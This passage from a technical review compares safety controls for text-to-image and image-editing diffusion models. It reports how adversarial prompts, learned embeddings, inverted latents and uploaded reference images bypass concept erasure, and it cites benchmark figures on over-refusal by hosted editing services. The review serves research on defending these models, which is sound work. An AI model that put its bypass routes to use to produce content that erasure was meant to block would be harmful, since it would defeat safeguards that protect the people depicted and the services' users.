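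TEA also works on a newer architecture, Stable Diffusion 3.5. When Farashah and colleagues retrained all three of the model's text encoders with TEA, average attack success fell from 42.79% to 7.49%, compared with 24.86% with DES.

Other recent controls act on the encoder's output without changing its weights. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied the marker that CLIP places at the end of every prompt. The encoder gathers information from the whole prompt at that position, and the resulting vectors for ordinary and adversarial prompts form separate clusters. SafeGuider runs a small classifier on this one vector. If the classifier flags a prompt, a search removes words until the embedding scores as safe while staying reasonably similar to the original. The model then generates an image from the remaining words.

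SafeGuider's classifier missed at most 5.48% of unsafe prompts in any test set, and it wrongly flagged only 0.70% and 0.15% of the prompts in two harmless sets. GuardT2I, a competing filter, blocked almost three quarters of the prompts in one of those harmless sets. However, the comparison with model edits counts an attack on SafeGuider as successful if the prompt gets past the classifier, but an attack on an edited model as successful if it produces an unsafe picture. On sexual prompts from Ring-A-Bell, SafeGuider's classifier missed only 0.01%, but the removal rate for nudity after the repair step was 81.71%. To get a failure rate as low as 0.01%, an operator would have to refuse flagged prompts instead of repairing them.

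Qi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SafeGuider works. The most successful attack worked 1.84% of the time, because prompts that looked safe to the classifier mostly produced safe pictures. Direct changes to the embedding could get past the classifier, but the researchers excluded this case because no valid prompt produces such an embedding. This reasoning holds for a text-only service, but not where users can supply embeddings or run the model themselves.

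Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, combined the conditioning embedding with information from the developing picture. At each denoising step, a small network reads the embedding, the current latent and the step number. If it judges the state unsafe, it replaces each token's vector c with

ĉ = c + α·Δ·‖c‖

Here Δ is a learned direction towards safe content, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the change. A mask limits the change to the tokens that carry the forbidden concept.

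Detection is more reliable when the detector reads the latent as well as the text. On MMA prompts, a detector given only text was correct at 51.68% of steps on average, compared with 74.72% for one also given the latent and the step number. In principle, the second detector might also catch content that entered through a reference picture or an inverted latent. However, Liu and colleagues considered only attackers who send prompts, and SafeRedir can respond only by changing the text embedding, which may not be enough to remove content that did not come from the prompt.

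Against prompts, SafeRedir performed about as well as AdvUnlearn. Attack success was 0.70% on I2P, a collection of real user prompts, and 1.73% on MMA, compared with 1.88% and 1.03% for AdvUnlearn. Liu and colleagues also modified UnlearnDiffAtk to evade their detector, but this version succeeded at most 7.81% of the time, compared with 9.38% for the unmodified attack. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less, so the modified attack was probably not a demanding test.

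Safe text embedding guidance is related but needs no training. Liu and colleagues describe it as adjusting the text embedding during generation according to a safety score for the expected image.

### How far the numbers agree

Several of these papers tested the same controls with attacks of the same name, so it's possible to check how well their results match.

| Control | Attack | Farashah and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
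|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | MMA | 45.60% | 51.12% | 5.87% |
| ESD | Ring-A-Bell | 26.17% | 84.77% | not tested |
| ESD | P4D | 26.10% | 77.92% | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | MMA | 2.10% | not tested | 1.03% |

Results for ESD vary too much for any single figure to describe the method. The teams made different choices, each of which could have changed the rate. For example, Qi and colleagues generated three images per prompt, and Farashah and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold for MMA. ESD also comes in more than one version.

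AdvUnlearn's results are far more consistent on MMA than under UnlearnDiffAtk, which supports the claim that encoder edits resist fixed sets of adversarial prompts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang and colleagues reported 21.13% for nudity and 2% for Van Gogh's style, but Liu and colleagues got 4.69% and 53.12% when they repeated the attack. The 2% figure for style is therefore not a safe estimate of what another tester would find. Differences in prompts, detectors and attack settings may all have contributed to the gap.

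Test results can depend as much on the detector as on the control. When Farashah and colleagues loaded TEA's encoders into FLUX.1 [dev], NudeNet still reported nudity for 48.10% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. The flagged examples they inspected included clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged 16.46% of the same images. The gap was larger for the unedited model on MMA prompts, where NudeNet flagged 67.90% of images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.50%.

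### What a longer search finds

If testers find no prompt that gets past a safety control, they have shown only that their particular search failed. Such a prompt may still exist, and the result depends on how long they searched.

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured this effect on SD-Turbo, a fast model in the Stable Diffusion family. They applied ESD, UCE and TraSCE, three controls against sexual content, to separate copies of the model. TraSCE steers generation without retraining. They then attacked each copy with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

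At 100 queries, measured leakage was 0% for ESD, UCE and TraSCE. At 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for TraSCE. The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds, and the worst runs reached 20% for ESD and 80% for the other two. Leakage had not levelled off for any of the three methods.

Repeated attempts make a rare success more likely, as does generating more images per input. If each query had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 queries would produce at least one success about 1% of the time, and 10,000 queries about 63% of the time. Real attacks also use the results of earlier attempts, so 100 queries without a success are weak evidence that a control works.

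None of the three controls in this experiment is an encoder edit, and the curves for encoder edits such as SafeText, AdvUnlearn and TEA might rise more slowly. But their published attack rates also come from limited searches, and without a curve a reader can't tell how much a longer search would raise them.

### What a statistical bound covers

As an alternative, Mansi and colleagues proposed a certificate, an upper limit on the probability that an edited model produces the concept for inputs from a defined region. For each concept, they took 600 prompts and trained a linear classifier to find the direction in which embeddings of such prompts differ from those of neutral prompts. They moved each prompt's embedding along this direction to points near the boundary where a second classifier stops recognising the concept. They then gave the denoiser the embeddings that still carried the concept,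 with fresh random noise, and used an image classifier to check whether the concept appeared in the pictures.

The confidence level comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent trials give a measured rate μ̂ and the true rate is μ, then

Pr(μ − μ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The researchers needed ln(250)/(2 × 0.015²), or about 12,270, images to have less than a 0.004 chance of underestimating the true rate by 0.015 or more. For the text steps, which take much less computation, they used a margin of 0.005 and about 138,000 samples.

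The final bound is a sum:

p ≤ a + b + e₁ + e₂ + margins

Here a is the share of moved embeddings in which the classifier no longer found the concept, all counted as leaks to keep the bound conservative. b is the share of images that the image classifier flagged, and e₁ and e₂ are the two classifiers' error rates. For violence on the unedited SDXL-Turbo model, the sum is 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.040 = 0.737, at 99% confidence.

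Only 0.158 of that total comes from pictures in which the classifier found violence. The rest allows for what the researchers couldn't measure exactly, so a high bound isn't evidence of high leakage. Mansi and colleagues treat the gap between their bounds and the attack rates as risk that the attacks failed to reveal. For celebrities erased from SD-Turbo with the SSD method, the bound was 65.2% and the best attack reached 13.3%, but much of that gap could exist because the bound is loose.

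Some of the published bounds look too low. The margins add 0.04, and the reported error rates of the SD-Turbo classifiers add about 0.13. Yet the average bound for UCE on artistic styles is 0.051, which is possible only if the classifiers made almost no errors on those styles.

The certified region is also narrow. It consists of stretches of a line through each of 600 prompts, in a conditioning embedding space that has 59,136 dimensions (77 × 768) for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Within that region, the bound applies to an average. If 1% of the sampled points always produced the concept and the others never did, p would be 1%, and an attacker who found those points would succeed every time.

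The theorem applies only to the sampled region, and many text prompts fall outside it, so a text-only attack can exceed the bound without contradicting the theorem. This happened in 4 of the 36 combinations of model, control and type of concept. For artistic styles erased from SD-Turbo with MACE, the bound was 42.7% and the best attack succeeded 50.2% of the time. The successful prompts were mostly meaningless strings of words, and Mansi and colleagues call them unrealistic, but a determined user can still type them.

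The certificate covers slightly more than prompts, because the moved embeddings enter the denoiser directly. It doesn't cover reference images, adapters or replacement encoders. It also doesn't cover inverted latents, because every trial starts from random noise. None of the six controls that Mansi and colleagues certified is an encoder edit, and extending the method to one would require choosing which encoder produces the embeddings. If the original encoder produced them, the test would measure the unedited model's leakage. A bound computed with the edited encoder would hold only for users who can't bypass that encoder.

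## Tests with learned embeddings and inverted images

A user who can supply an embedding or a starting latent does not need to find words that get past a control. To measure how much difference this makes, Weng, Liao and colleagues (*M-ErasureBench*, 2025) tried to bring back the same concepts in a set of edited models through text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents.

### The M-ErasureBench set-up

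Weng and colleagues tested UCE, ESD and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using each to erase ten classes of object, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. Receler adds a small set of weights to the U-Net and trains them with adversarial prompts so that the edit also holds for unusual wording. All three methods edit the U-Net, so the benchmark has no results for encoder-only edits such as SafeText or TEA.

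Weng and colleagues also don't specify which version of ESD they used, and the choice matters. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that learned embeddings brought concepts back in 65.9% of images from the version that edits cross-attention and 31.8% from the version that edits the other weights.

For each class, the unedited model generated 150 pictures from five short prompts. To make the other inputs, the researchers fitted a token embedding to each picture and placed it in the same prompts, and they also computed an inverted latent for each picture. The object detector GroundingDINO checked every output for the class. It detected the class in 96.1% of the original pictures, so a model that copied them perfectly would score only about 96%.

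Weng and colleagues fitted the embeddings and latents both on the edited model, which requires access to its weights, and on the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is public. Either way, the user must be able to feed the result into the edited model, which a text-only service doesn't allow.

### Results for learned embeddings

The table gives concept reproduction rates averaged over the ten classes.

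| Control | Text prompts | Adversarial prompts | Embeddings fitted on the edited model | Embeddings fitted on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% | not reported | not reported |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 91.1% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 90.4% | 35.7% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.0% | 12.4% |

Embeddings fitted on the edited model almost cancelled the effect of ESD and UCE. For UCE, the reason is likely the same as in the toy model, where a projection edit misses directions that don't overlap with the erased embedding. Embeddings fitted on the original model probably produce encodings close to the erased one, so the edit still blocks many of them. Fitting on the edited model favours directions that the edit misses.

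Someone without the edited weights can get higher rates than those in the last column. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the source pictures before fitting on the original model, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but only to 15.1% for Receler.

Receler's adversarial training used prompts, but it also gave some protection against learned embeddings. That protection varied widely between classes, and a class that rarely came back with text prompts could still come back often with embeddings. In Weng and colleagues' per-class results, embeddings fitted on the edited model brought back birds in 18.0% of images and dogs in 92.0%. Text prompts had brought back dogs only 2.0% of the time, less often than birds.

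The two cells marked "not reported" limit what can be concluded from the other figures. An embedding fitted to a single picture may be so poor that the unedited model would also have failed to draw the object from it. Receler appeared to block an embedding from the original model in 87.6% of images, but some of those images could lack the object because the embedding was poor.

### Results for inverted latents

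The sampler in these tests adds no noise between steps, so a given starting latent and prompt always produce the same picture. Researchers can therefore run the steps approximately in reverse to estimate the starting latent for an existing picture. Image-editing software uses the same technique to change part of a photograph while keeping the rest.

With an empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions are identical, and classifier-free guidance drops out:

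(1 + w)·ε_θ(z_t, ∅) − w·ε_θ(z_t, ∅) = ε_θ(z_t, ∅)

The latent then determines the picture without any influence from words. Weng and colleagues compared this case with three short prompts: the word "image", the word "object" and the name of the erased class.

| Control | Latents computed on | Empty prompt | "image" | "object" | Class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | edited model | 92.9% | 70.7% | 55.7% | 57.5% |
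| ESD | original model | 57.3% | 40.7% | 53.1% | 39.5% |
| UCE | edited model | 94.9% | 74.7% | 47.9% | 91.2% |
| UCE | original model | 95.2% | 58.9% | 36.9% | 34.7% |
| Receler | edited model | 94.4% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% |
| Receler | original model | 79.0% | 44.8% | 54.4% | 28.0% |

With an empty prompt and access to the edited model, all three controls scored within four points of the 96.1% that perfect copies would have reached. UCE did no better when the latents came from the original model. An empty prompt should overlap little with "dog" or "truck", so the UCE-edited model treats the latent almost exactly as the original would. ESD and Receler evidently also changed how the model behaves without text, because latents from the original model worked less often on them.

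Adding words to the prompt weakened the effect of the inverted latent. Even "image", which names no object, lowered every rate by at least 16 points, because guidance pulls the picture towards whatever the prompt describes. So the latent mostly determines the picture when the prompt is empty, but otherwise the text also influences it. The latent still had an effect when the prompt contained text, since every rate in the table is higher than the same control's rate with ordinary prompts and random noise.

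The latents can come from a different version of the model. With an empty prompt, latents computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave rates of 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler on edited copies of version 1.4. Weng and colleagues write that this mismatch consistently gave higher rates than latents from the original 1.4 model. Their numbers support this for ESD and Receler, but UCE's rate fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

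### Evidence on an encoder edit

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested their own encoder edit, AdvUnlearn, with learned embeddings and with three attacks that search for prompts. The table compares the embeddings with UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest of the three attacks for every concept.

| Erased concept | Attack success, text | Attack success, learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
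| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

AdvUnlearn's retrained encoder processed all of these embeddings and seems to have had some effect on them, since more than half of the attempts failed in every row. But its training had prepared it much better for text. The relative gap between text and embedding attacks is smallest for nudity, where text attacks already succeeded fairly often. For Van Gogh's style, text attacks almost always failed, but more than a quarter of the embedding attacks succeeded.

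These percentages aren't comparable with M-ErasureBench's because the concepts, detectors and fitting methods differ. AdvUnlearn's 39.44% therefore doesn't show that it resists learned embeddings better than Receler, which scored 56.0%. No study described here tests an encoder edit and a denoiser edit with the same learned-embedding test.

Inverted latents, which bypass the encoder, are a harder case. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested AdvUnlearn and eight other methods with such latents on the same six concepts. They computed a latent for each picture of an erased concept and checked how closely the edited model rebuilt the picture from it.

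With AdvUnlearn, a detector found each of the six concepts in the same share of rebuilt pictures as with the unedited model, from 78% for tench to 100% for nudity. The rebuilt pictures were also equally close to their sources. For nudity, their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel-level similarity (higher is closer), was 34.22 decibels with AdvUnlearn and 34.21 without it. Rusanovsky and colleagues supplied each picture's caption along with the latent, so the edited encoder was active throughout.

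The evidence for newer encoder edits still comes mostly from text. For example, Farashah and colleagues define TEA's attacker as someone who writes prompts or optimises them with full access to the model. They also kept the table of token embeddings frozen during training, so TEA's protection against a learned embedding depends entirely on the layers that process that embedding.

### Whether the input supplies the concept

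Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept. A serious objection is that an embedding or latent made from a picture of a dog already contains information about that dog, and the edited model may simply be decoding it. Zhang and colleagues raise this point about their own results, noting that textual inversion can represent objects that were absent from a model's training data.

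The objection is stronger when the input can hold more information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a token embedding has 768 numbers. A starting latent has 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, which is as many as the compressed picture itself, so it has room for the whole picture. With a token embedding, the model has to supply much more of the picture from what it learned in training.

The objection is nearly decisive for latents. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that unconstrained inversion could make even a randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing, reproduce the target concept. So reproducing a concept doesn't by itself prove that an edited model remembers it.

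The results of Rusanovsky and colleagues support the same conclusion, although they interpret them as evidence of memory. The nine methods they tested range from light to heavy edits, yet the similarity scores for nudity all fell between 34.05 and 34.32 decibels. Zhang and colleagues had left two of these methods, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, out of their own nudity comparison because the edits damaged ordinary images so badly that FID exceeded 100. Models edited with these two methods still rebuilt the pictures as faithfully as the unedited model did, so the test reveals little about what any of the models has retained.

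Rusanovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and also measured how likely each latent was as a sample of random noise. If an edited model could produce a church only from a very unusual latent, they reasoned, the latent was doing the work. They compared latents for the erased concept, E, with latents for ordinary reference pictures, R:

d(E, R) = EMD(NLL(E), NLL(N)) / EMD(NLL(R), NLL(N))

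NLL is the negative log-likelihood of a latent, N stands for random noise, and EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures the distance between two sets of values. A ratio near 1 means the erased concept needs latents no more unusual than those for other pictures, and successful erasure should give a high ratio. With one latent per picture, the highest ratio in the detailed results was 2.43, for ESD on parachutes, but the unedited model already scored 2.17. For AdvUnlearn on churches, the ratio was 2.02, compared with 2.06 for the unedited model. In a second test, the researchers looked for several very different latents for each picture. The ratio reached 6.57 for ESD on Van Gogh's style, but the unedited model already scored 4.89.

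This is only a partial answer to the objection. For a latent z with k numbers,

NLL(z) = (k/2)·log(2π) + ½·‖z‖²

The measure depends on z only through its length, so it would rate a latent of ordinary length as likely noise even if the latent still held the outline of a church. The ratio can also hide damage that affects all pictures. When Scissorhands was used to erase nudity, the distance from true noise was about seven times the unedited model's for the erased concept and about twelve times for the reference pictures, yet the resulting ratio was an unremarkable 0.80.

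In one useful check, the researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model rebuilt the scrambled picture, but at only 15 decibels, and its latent was less likely than that of the intact church. So familiarity with a picture affects the outcome to some degree. But the check is limited as a stand-in for a model that had never seen a church, because such a model could still know bricks, windows and sky, whereas a scrambled image is strange in every part.

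Learned embeddings are better evidence of retained knowledge than inverted images. They are much smaller, and in M-ErasureBench each one had to work with fresh random noise, so the model couldn't return the source picture. The results also depended strongly on which model the researchers fitted the embedding on, which suggests that the embedding didn't carry a complete description of a dog that any model could decode. But this doesn't establish that the edited model retained knowledge of dogs in particular, because it might assemble one from what it retained about wolves and foxes.

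Testing an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the concept would settle the matter. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without one digit, and found that learned embeddings worked significantly worse for the missing digit. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that the embedding supplies everything. However, handwritten digits are very different from photographs, and the result doesn't show how much an embedding could supply in a large model trained on many related concepts.

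With such a control, a study could estimate how much of the effect comes from retained knowledge:

retained share = (r_edited − r_absent) / (r_original − r_absent)

Here r is the reproduction rate with the same kind of input, measured on the edited model, the model that never saw the concept (r_absent) and the original model (r_original). Suppose the original scores 95% and the edited model 90%. If the model that never saw the concept scores 15%, the retained share is 75/80, or 94%, and the edit has removed very little. If it scores 85%, the share is 5/10, or 50%, but a few points of sampling error could change that greatly. For inverted latents, r_absent may be so close to r_original that the test can't distinguish what the model remembers from what it copies from the input.

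M-ErasureBench reports only r_edited for embeddings and latents. The unedited model's rate would be easy to add. Adding the rate for a model without the concept would take a lot of compute, since it means training a large generator from scratch on filtered data. That test would also have to account for the text encoder, because CLIP was trained on its own collection of captioned pictures and may encode the concept even if the denoiser doesn't.

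An inverted latent with an empty prompt mostly returns a picture that the user already had, whereas a learned embedding can place the concept in new pictures. That is a more serious failure, whether the concept came from the model or the embedding. If embeddings turn out to supply much of the concept themselves, removing it from the training data wouldn't fully protect against them either.

### IRECE, a repair during generation

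Weng and colleagues also proposed a repair called IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). It intervenes once, about a fifth of the way through the denoising steps that form the image, and leaves the edited weights unchanged.

IRECE first locates the concept. Each cross-attention layer produces a map of how strongly every position in the image responds to the concept's name. The method enlarges these maps to a common size and adds them into a single map A. It then marks the positions where the total reaches a threshold τ:

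M(i, j) = 1 if A(i, j) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

Finally, it replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise ξ:

z_t* = (1 − M) ⊙ z_t + M ⊙ ξ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. Denoising continues from z_t*, and the edited model has to fill the gap without the information the inverted latent held there. IRECE directly addresses the objection about supplied information because it works whether the concept came from the latent or from the weights.

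The table shows the reproduction rates for inverted latents with an empty prompt.

| Control | Latents from the edited model | The same with IRECE | Latents from the original model | The same with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

With latents from the edited model, IRECE lowered the rates by 40 to 58 percentage points, but they all stayed well above the rates for ordinary text prompts, which were between 15.0% and 26.5%. The effect also varied by object. With ESD, the rate for trucks fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, while the rate for automobiles fell only from 98.0% to 62.7%. When the prompt named the class, IRECE helped ESD much less, lowering its rate from 57.5% to 44.2%.

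A few of the published IRECE figures contain errors. One table gives UCE's starting average as 90.67%, but the ten class rates beside it average 94.93%, which this report uses instead. For Receler with the class name as the prompt, the results for frogs, horses and ships are identical to UCE's before and after the repair, and the starting rates contradict Receler's results elsewhere in the paper. The average for that case is therefore unreliable.

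If IRECE adds noise too early, it disrupts the whole composition, and if it adds noise too late, too few steps remain to fill the gap. A low threshold removes neighbouring objects, while a high one leaves traces of the concept. Weng and colleagues say that the rest of the picture stays largely intact, but they support this with example images rather than a quality score. They also report no results for pictures that never contained the concept, so the effect on ordinary users' images is unknown.

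IRECE was tested only on inverted latents. The results may not carry over to learned embeddings, which keep steering the denoiser after the intervention and could rebuild the concept in the cleared area. The concept to look for must also be specified in advance, and the method relies on cross-attention maps, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 don't produce in the same form. Like other controls that act during generation, IRECE can protect a hosted model, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave it out.

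## Tests with image prompts and reference images

Few services let a user supply an embedding or a starting latent, but many accept an uploaded image. The model may process the image through a separate adapter or in the same attention layers as the text, and this determines whether a control on the text path also limits what the image contributes.

### How IP-Adapter adds a picture

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, gave Stable Diffusion image prompts without changing any of its weights. A CLIP image encoder summarises the picture as one vector, and a small trained network turns that vector into four image tokens. Each cross-attention layer has two new matrices for these tokens, W′_K and W′_V. With c for the text embedding and c_i for the image tokens, the layer computes

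Z = Attention(Q, W_K·c, W_V·c) + λ·Attention(Q, W′_K·c_i, W′_V·c_i)

The weight λ sets how strongly the image influences the output. As with the editing model in *AnyEdit*, encoder edits and projection edits act directly only on the first term, which carries the text.

The adapter also works on other models fine-tuned from the same base, probably including models with erased concepts. Ye and colleagues trained W′_K and W′_V starting from copies of the original W_K and W_V, the matrices that a projection edit changes. In the earlier toy model, suppose the adapter still has the original weights (0, 1, 1) and the image tokens encode the concept as (0, 1, 0). After a projection edit, a harmless prompt plus this picture gives a response of 0 + λ·1, or 0.5 at λ = 0.5.

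Earlier adapters joined the image features to the text features and sent both through the existing matrices, so a projection edit would have affected both. Ye and colleagues dropped that design because matrices trained on text lost detail from the picture. Their new design follows image prompts more faithfully, but projection edits no longer affect those prompts. A denoiser edit still can, because other layers process the sum of the text and image terms.

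### Reference images in the same attention as the text

FLUX.1 Kontext has no separate module for the reference picture. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, write its attention as a single calculation over text, output and reference tokens:

K = [K_text; K_out; K_ref], V = [V_text; V_out; V_ref]

The queries follow the same pattern, so each of the three groups can draw on all three. A control at this point could limit what the output takes from both the text and the picture, but not every control in joint attention does so. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes a concept's direction from the value vectors in models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but only from the text values, to protect image quality. Applied the same way to an editing model, the method would leave V_ref unchanged.

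Yang, Li and colleagues averaged attention scores over ten prompts and found that text strongly influenced the output only in about the first three steps, while a reference picture kept its influence through most of the process. A brief intervention at the start may therefore be enough for a prompt but not for a picture.

### Erasure methods under image conditioning

Image prompts can carry prohibited content past safeguards on text input. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) showed this for IP-Adapter, and *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed it for image-editing models.

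Yang, Li and colleagues provide the closest comparison between text and picture inputs. They applied the same controls against nudity to two models. They tested FLUX.1 [dev] with 854 prompts from I2P, and had FLUX.1 Kontext edit unsafe reference pictures made from I2P prompts. The table shows the number of outputs in which NudeNet found nudity and the percentage reduction from the unedited model.

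| Control | Unsafe images, text prompts | Reduction | Unsafe images, reference pictures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | | 175 | |
| DES | 81 | 61% | 115 | 34% |
| UCE | 53 | 74% | 102 | 42% |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 58% | 97 | 45% |
| ESD | 48 | 77% | 94 | 46% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 | 78% | 69 | 61% |
| UVR | 40 | 81% | 46 | 74% |

UVR is the researchers' own method, and EraseAnything fine-tunes FLUX with LoRA weights. Every control removed less when the content came from a picture instead of a text prompt, and DES, which edits the text encoder, removed the least. It is a little surprising that DES had any effect, since the reference picture bypasses the text encoder. However, the editing instruction still passes through the encoder, so DES may have changed how the model carried out some edits.

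The results also depend heavily on the reference images. With images made from a set of 1,039 adversarial prompts, EraseAnything lowered the count only from 402 to 400, compared with a drop from 449 to 265 on the matching text test.

In contrast, *ForceForget* (2026) reports that its erasure transfers well to image-to-image tasks, even though it changes only some key and value projections in cross-attention. Such tasks usually combine the picture with a prompt, and the edited projections can still act on the prompt. The result is therefore compatible with the formula for IP-Adapter, and it doesn't show that the edit would block a picture processed through its own key and value matrices.

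There is less evidence on image prompts than on learned embeddings. Weng and colleagues tested embeddings and inverted latents but no image adapters. No study described here tests AdvUnlearn, SafeText or TEA with an image prompt. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that even erasure methods designed to be robust, including AdvUnlearn, focus their protection on prompts or embeddings.

An image prompt or reference image may itself supply the concept, as an inverted latent may. These tests therefore measure whether a system produces the content, not what the model has retained.

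### Safety benchmarks for image editing

Benchmarks of complete systems measure the combined effect of the model and any filters around it. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and turned each into a text prompt, a request to edit one picture and a request to combine several pictures. The intended picture is the same in all three cases, so differences in the results reflect the type of input.

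GPT-5 produced harmful output in 26.4% of text cases, 29.0% of editing cases and 34.8% of cases that combined pictures. Gemini 2.5's rates were 44.0%, 51.6% and 43.5%. Editing led to harmful output more often than text did for both models, but combining pictures did so only for GPT-5.

Open models, by contrast, had lower rates with editing than with text. Qwen-Image's rate, for example, fell from 73.1% to 57.4%. A model that fails to carry out a complicated edit also fails to produce the harmful result, so the lower rates don't show that open models have better safeguards for pictures.

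Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested the risk in the picture separately from the risk in the instruction. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, pairs 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as a request to improve the image quality; three ask the system to hide or soften sensitive content; and three ask for something harmful. The table shows how often two hosted systems refused.

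| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral instruction | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral instruction | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Safe picture, harmful instruction | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful instruction | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Both systems reacted much more to text than to pictures. An unsafe picture raised the refusal rate by only 14 to 16 percentage points when the instruction was neutral, and made almost no difference when the instruction was harmful.

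The refusal rate of about 23% for unsafe pictures does not show how often the safety controls failed, because EditSafetyBench takes its 11 categories from a 2022 OpenAI policy that counts pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests as unsafe. Few people would want a service to refuse to brighten a photograph of a protest, and Yang, Wu and colleagues call the right response to such requests debatable. They also recorded only whether the service accepted a request, not whether the edited picture was harmful. The models they tested, gemini-2.5-flash-image and gpt-image-1-mini, date from 2025 and have newer successors.

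Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, found a similar imbalance in models that answer questions about pictures. JanusFlow, an open model, responded safely 50.5% of the time when both the question and the picture were unsafe, but only 19.3% of the time when the question was harmless. Of the seven tasks in their benchmark, safety was weakest on malicious image editing.

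They also showed that edited pictures are hard to judge. Their automated judge agreed with human annotators on 93.0% of edits when given the intent of the request, but on 79.9% when given only the result. A small edit can be harmful because of what the user asked for, and this may not be visible in the finished picture.

### Screening the input picture

A service can check an uploaded picture before generation starts. EditSafetyBench shows that this already works fairly well for sexual content. Across all nine instructions, GPT accepted 60.4% of requests with safe pictures in the sexual category and 14.8% of those with unsafe ones. Gemini accepted 65.2% and 24.4%, respectively. For hateful imagery, GPT accepted slightly more requests with unsafe pictures (68.1%) than with safe ones (65.9%). Yang, Wu and colleagues suggest that nudity classifiers are more mature, while judging hate or politics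 requires context.

Screening also blocks legitimate use. Gemini and GPT refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften unsafe pictures, although such edits reduce harm. On the benchmark's safe pictures, Gemini refused 10.9% of harmless requests and GPT refused 7.0%, compared with 3.6% and 0.7% on everyday pictures from another dataset. The published comparison uses benchmark averages of 14.0% and 11.5%, which include edits of unsafe pictures.

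Chen and colleagues tested a simpler screen for IP-Adapter. It compares the CLIP features of the uploaded picture with those of the word "Nudity", so it can catch a picture that looks harmless to a person but has features close to those of the word. With one Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter, the average similarity was 0.169 for harmless pictures and about 0.296 for manipulated ones, with standard deviations of 0.028 and 0.011. A threshold would separate the two groups well. With an adapter for another model, Kolors, the averages in one test were 0.145 and 0.191, with standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.027, so any threshold would miss some manipulated pictures or block some harmless ones.

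Services also define unsafe pictures differently. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a vision-language model to describe a picture and then explain whether it breaks a given policy. Its benchmark tests these judgments with edited pictures. The researchers had planned to turn safe pictures into harmful ones, but they could not because the editing tool blocked explicit content.

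Even an accurate screen would miss many of the cases in UniSAFE, in which the picture and the instruction are harmful only in combination. Catching those requires a control that checks the two together.

### More robust image encoders

Chen and colleagues also replaced IP-Adapter's image encoder with one trained using FARE. This method adjusts CLIP to give a slightly altered picture nearly the same features as the original, so that small pixel changes can't make CLIP encode a harmless picture as explicit.

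The new encoder reduced sexual output and followed harmless image prompts about as well as ESD did, and it balanced the two better than Safe Latent Diffusion. Its protection changed little as λ increased, whereas ESD and most settings of Safe Latent Diffusion let more sexual content through at higher λ. The version of ESD tested changes weights outside cross-attention, so even a denoiser edit only partly limited what the adapter supplied.

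Replacing the encoder makes the output less faithful, because IP-Adapter was trained on the original encoder's features and the new ones differ somewhat. Chen and colleagues suggest retraining the adapter to correct this. FARE also protects only against manipulated pictures. If a picture openly shows nudity, a more robust encoder will still encode it as nudity, so a service would need to screen pictures as well.

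### Controls on both inputs

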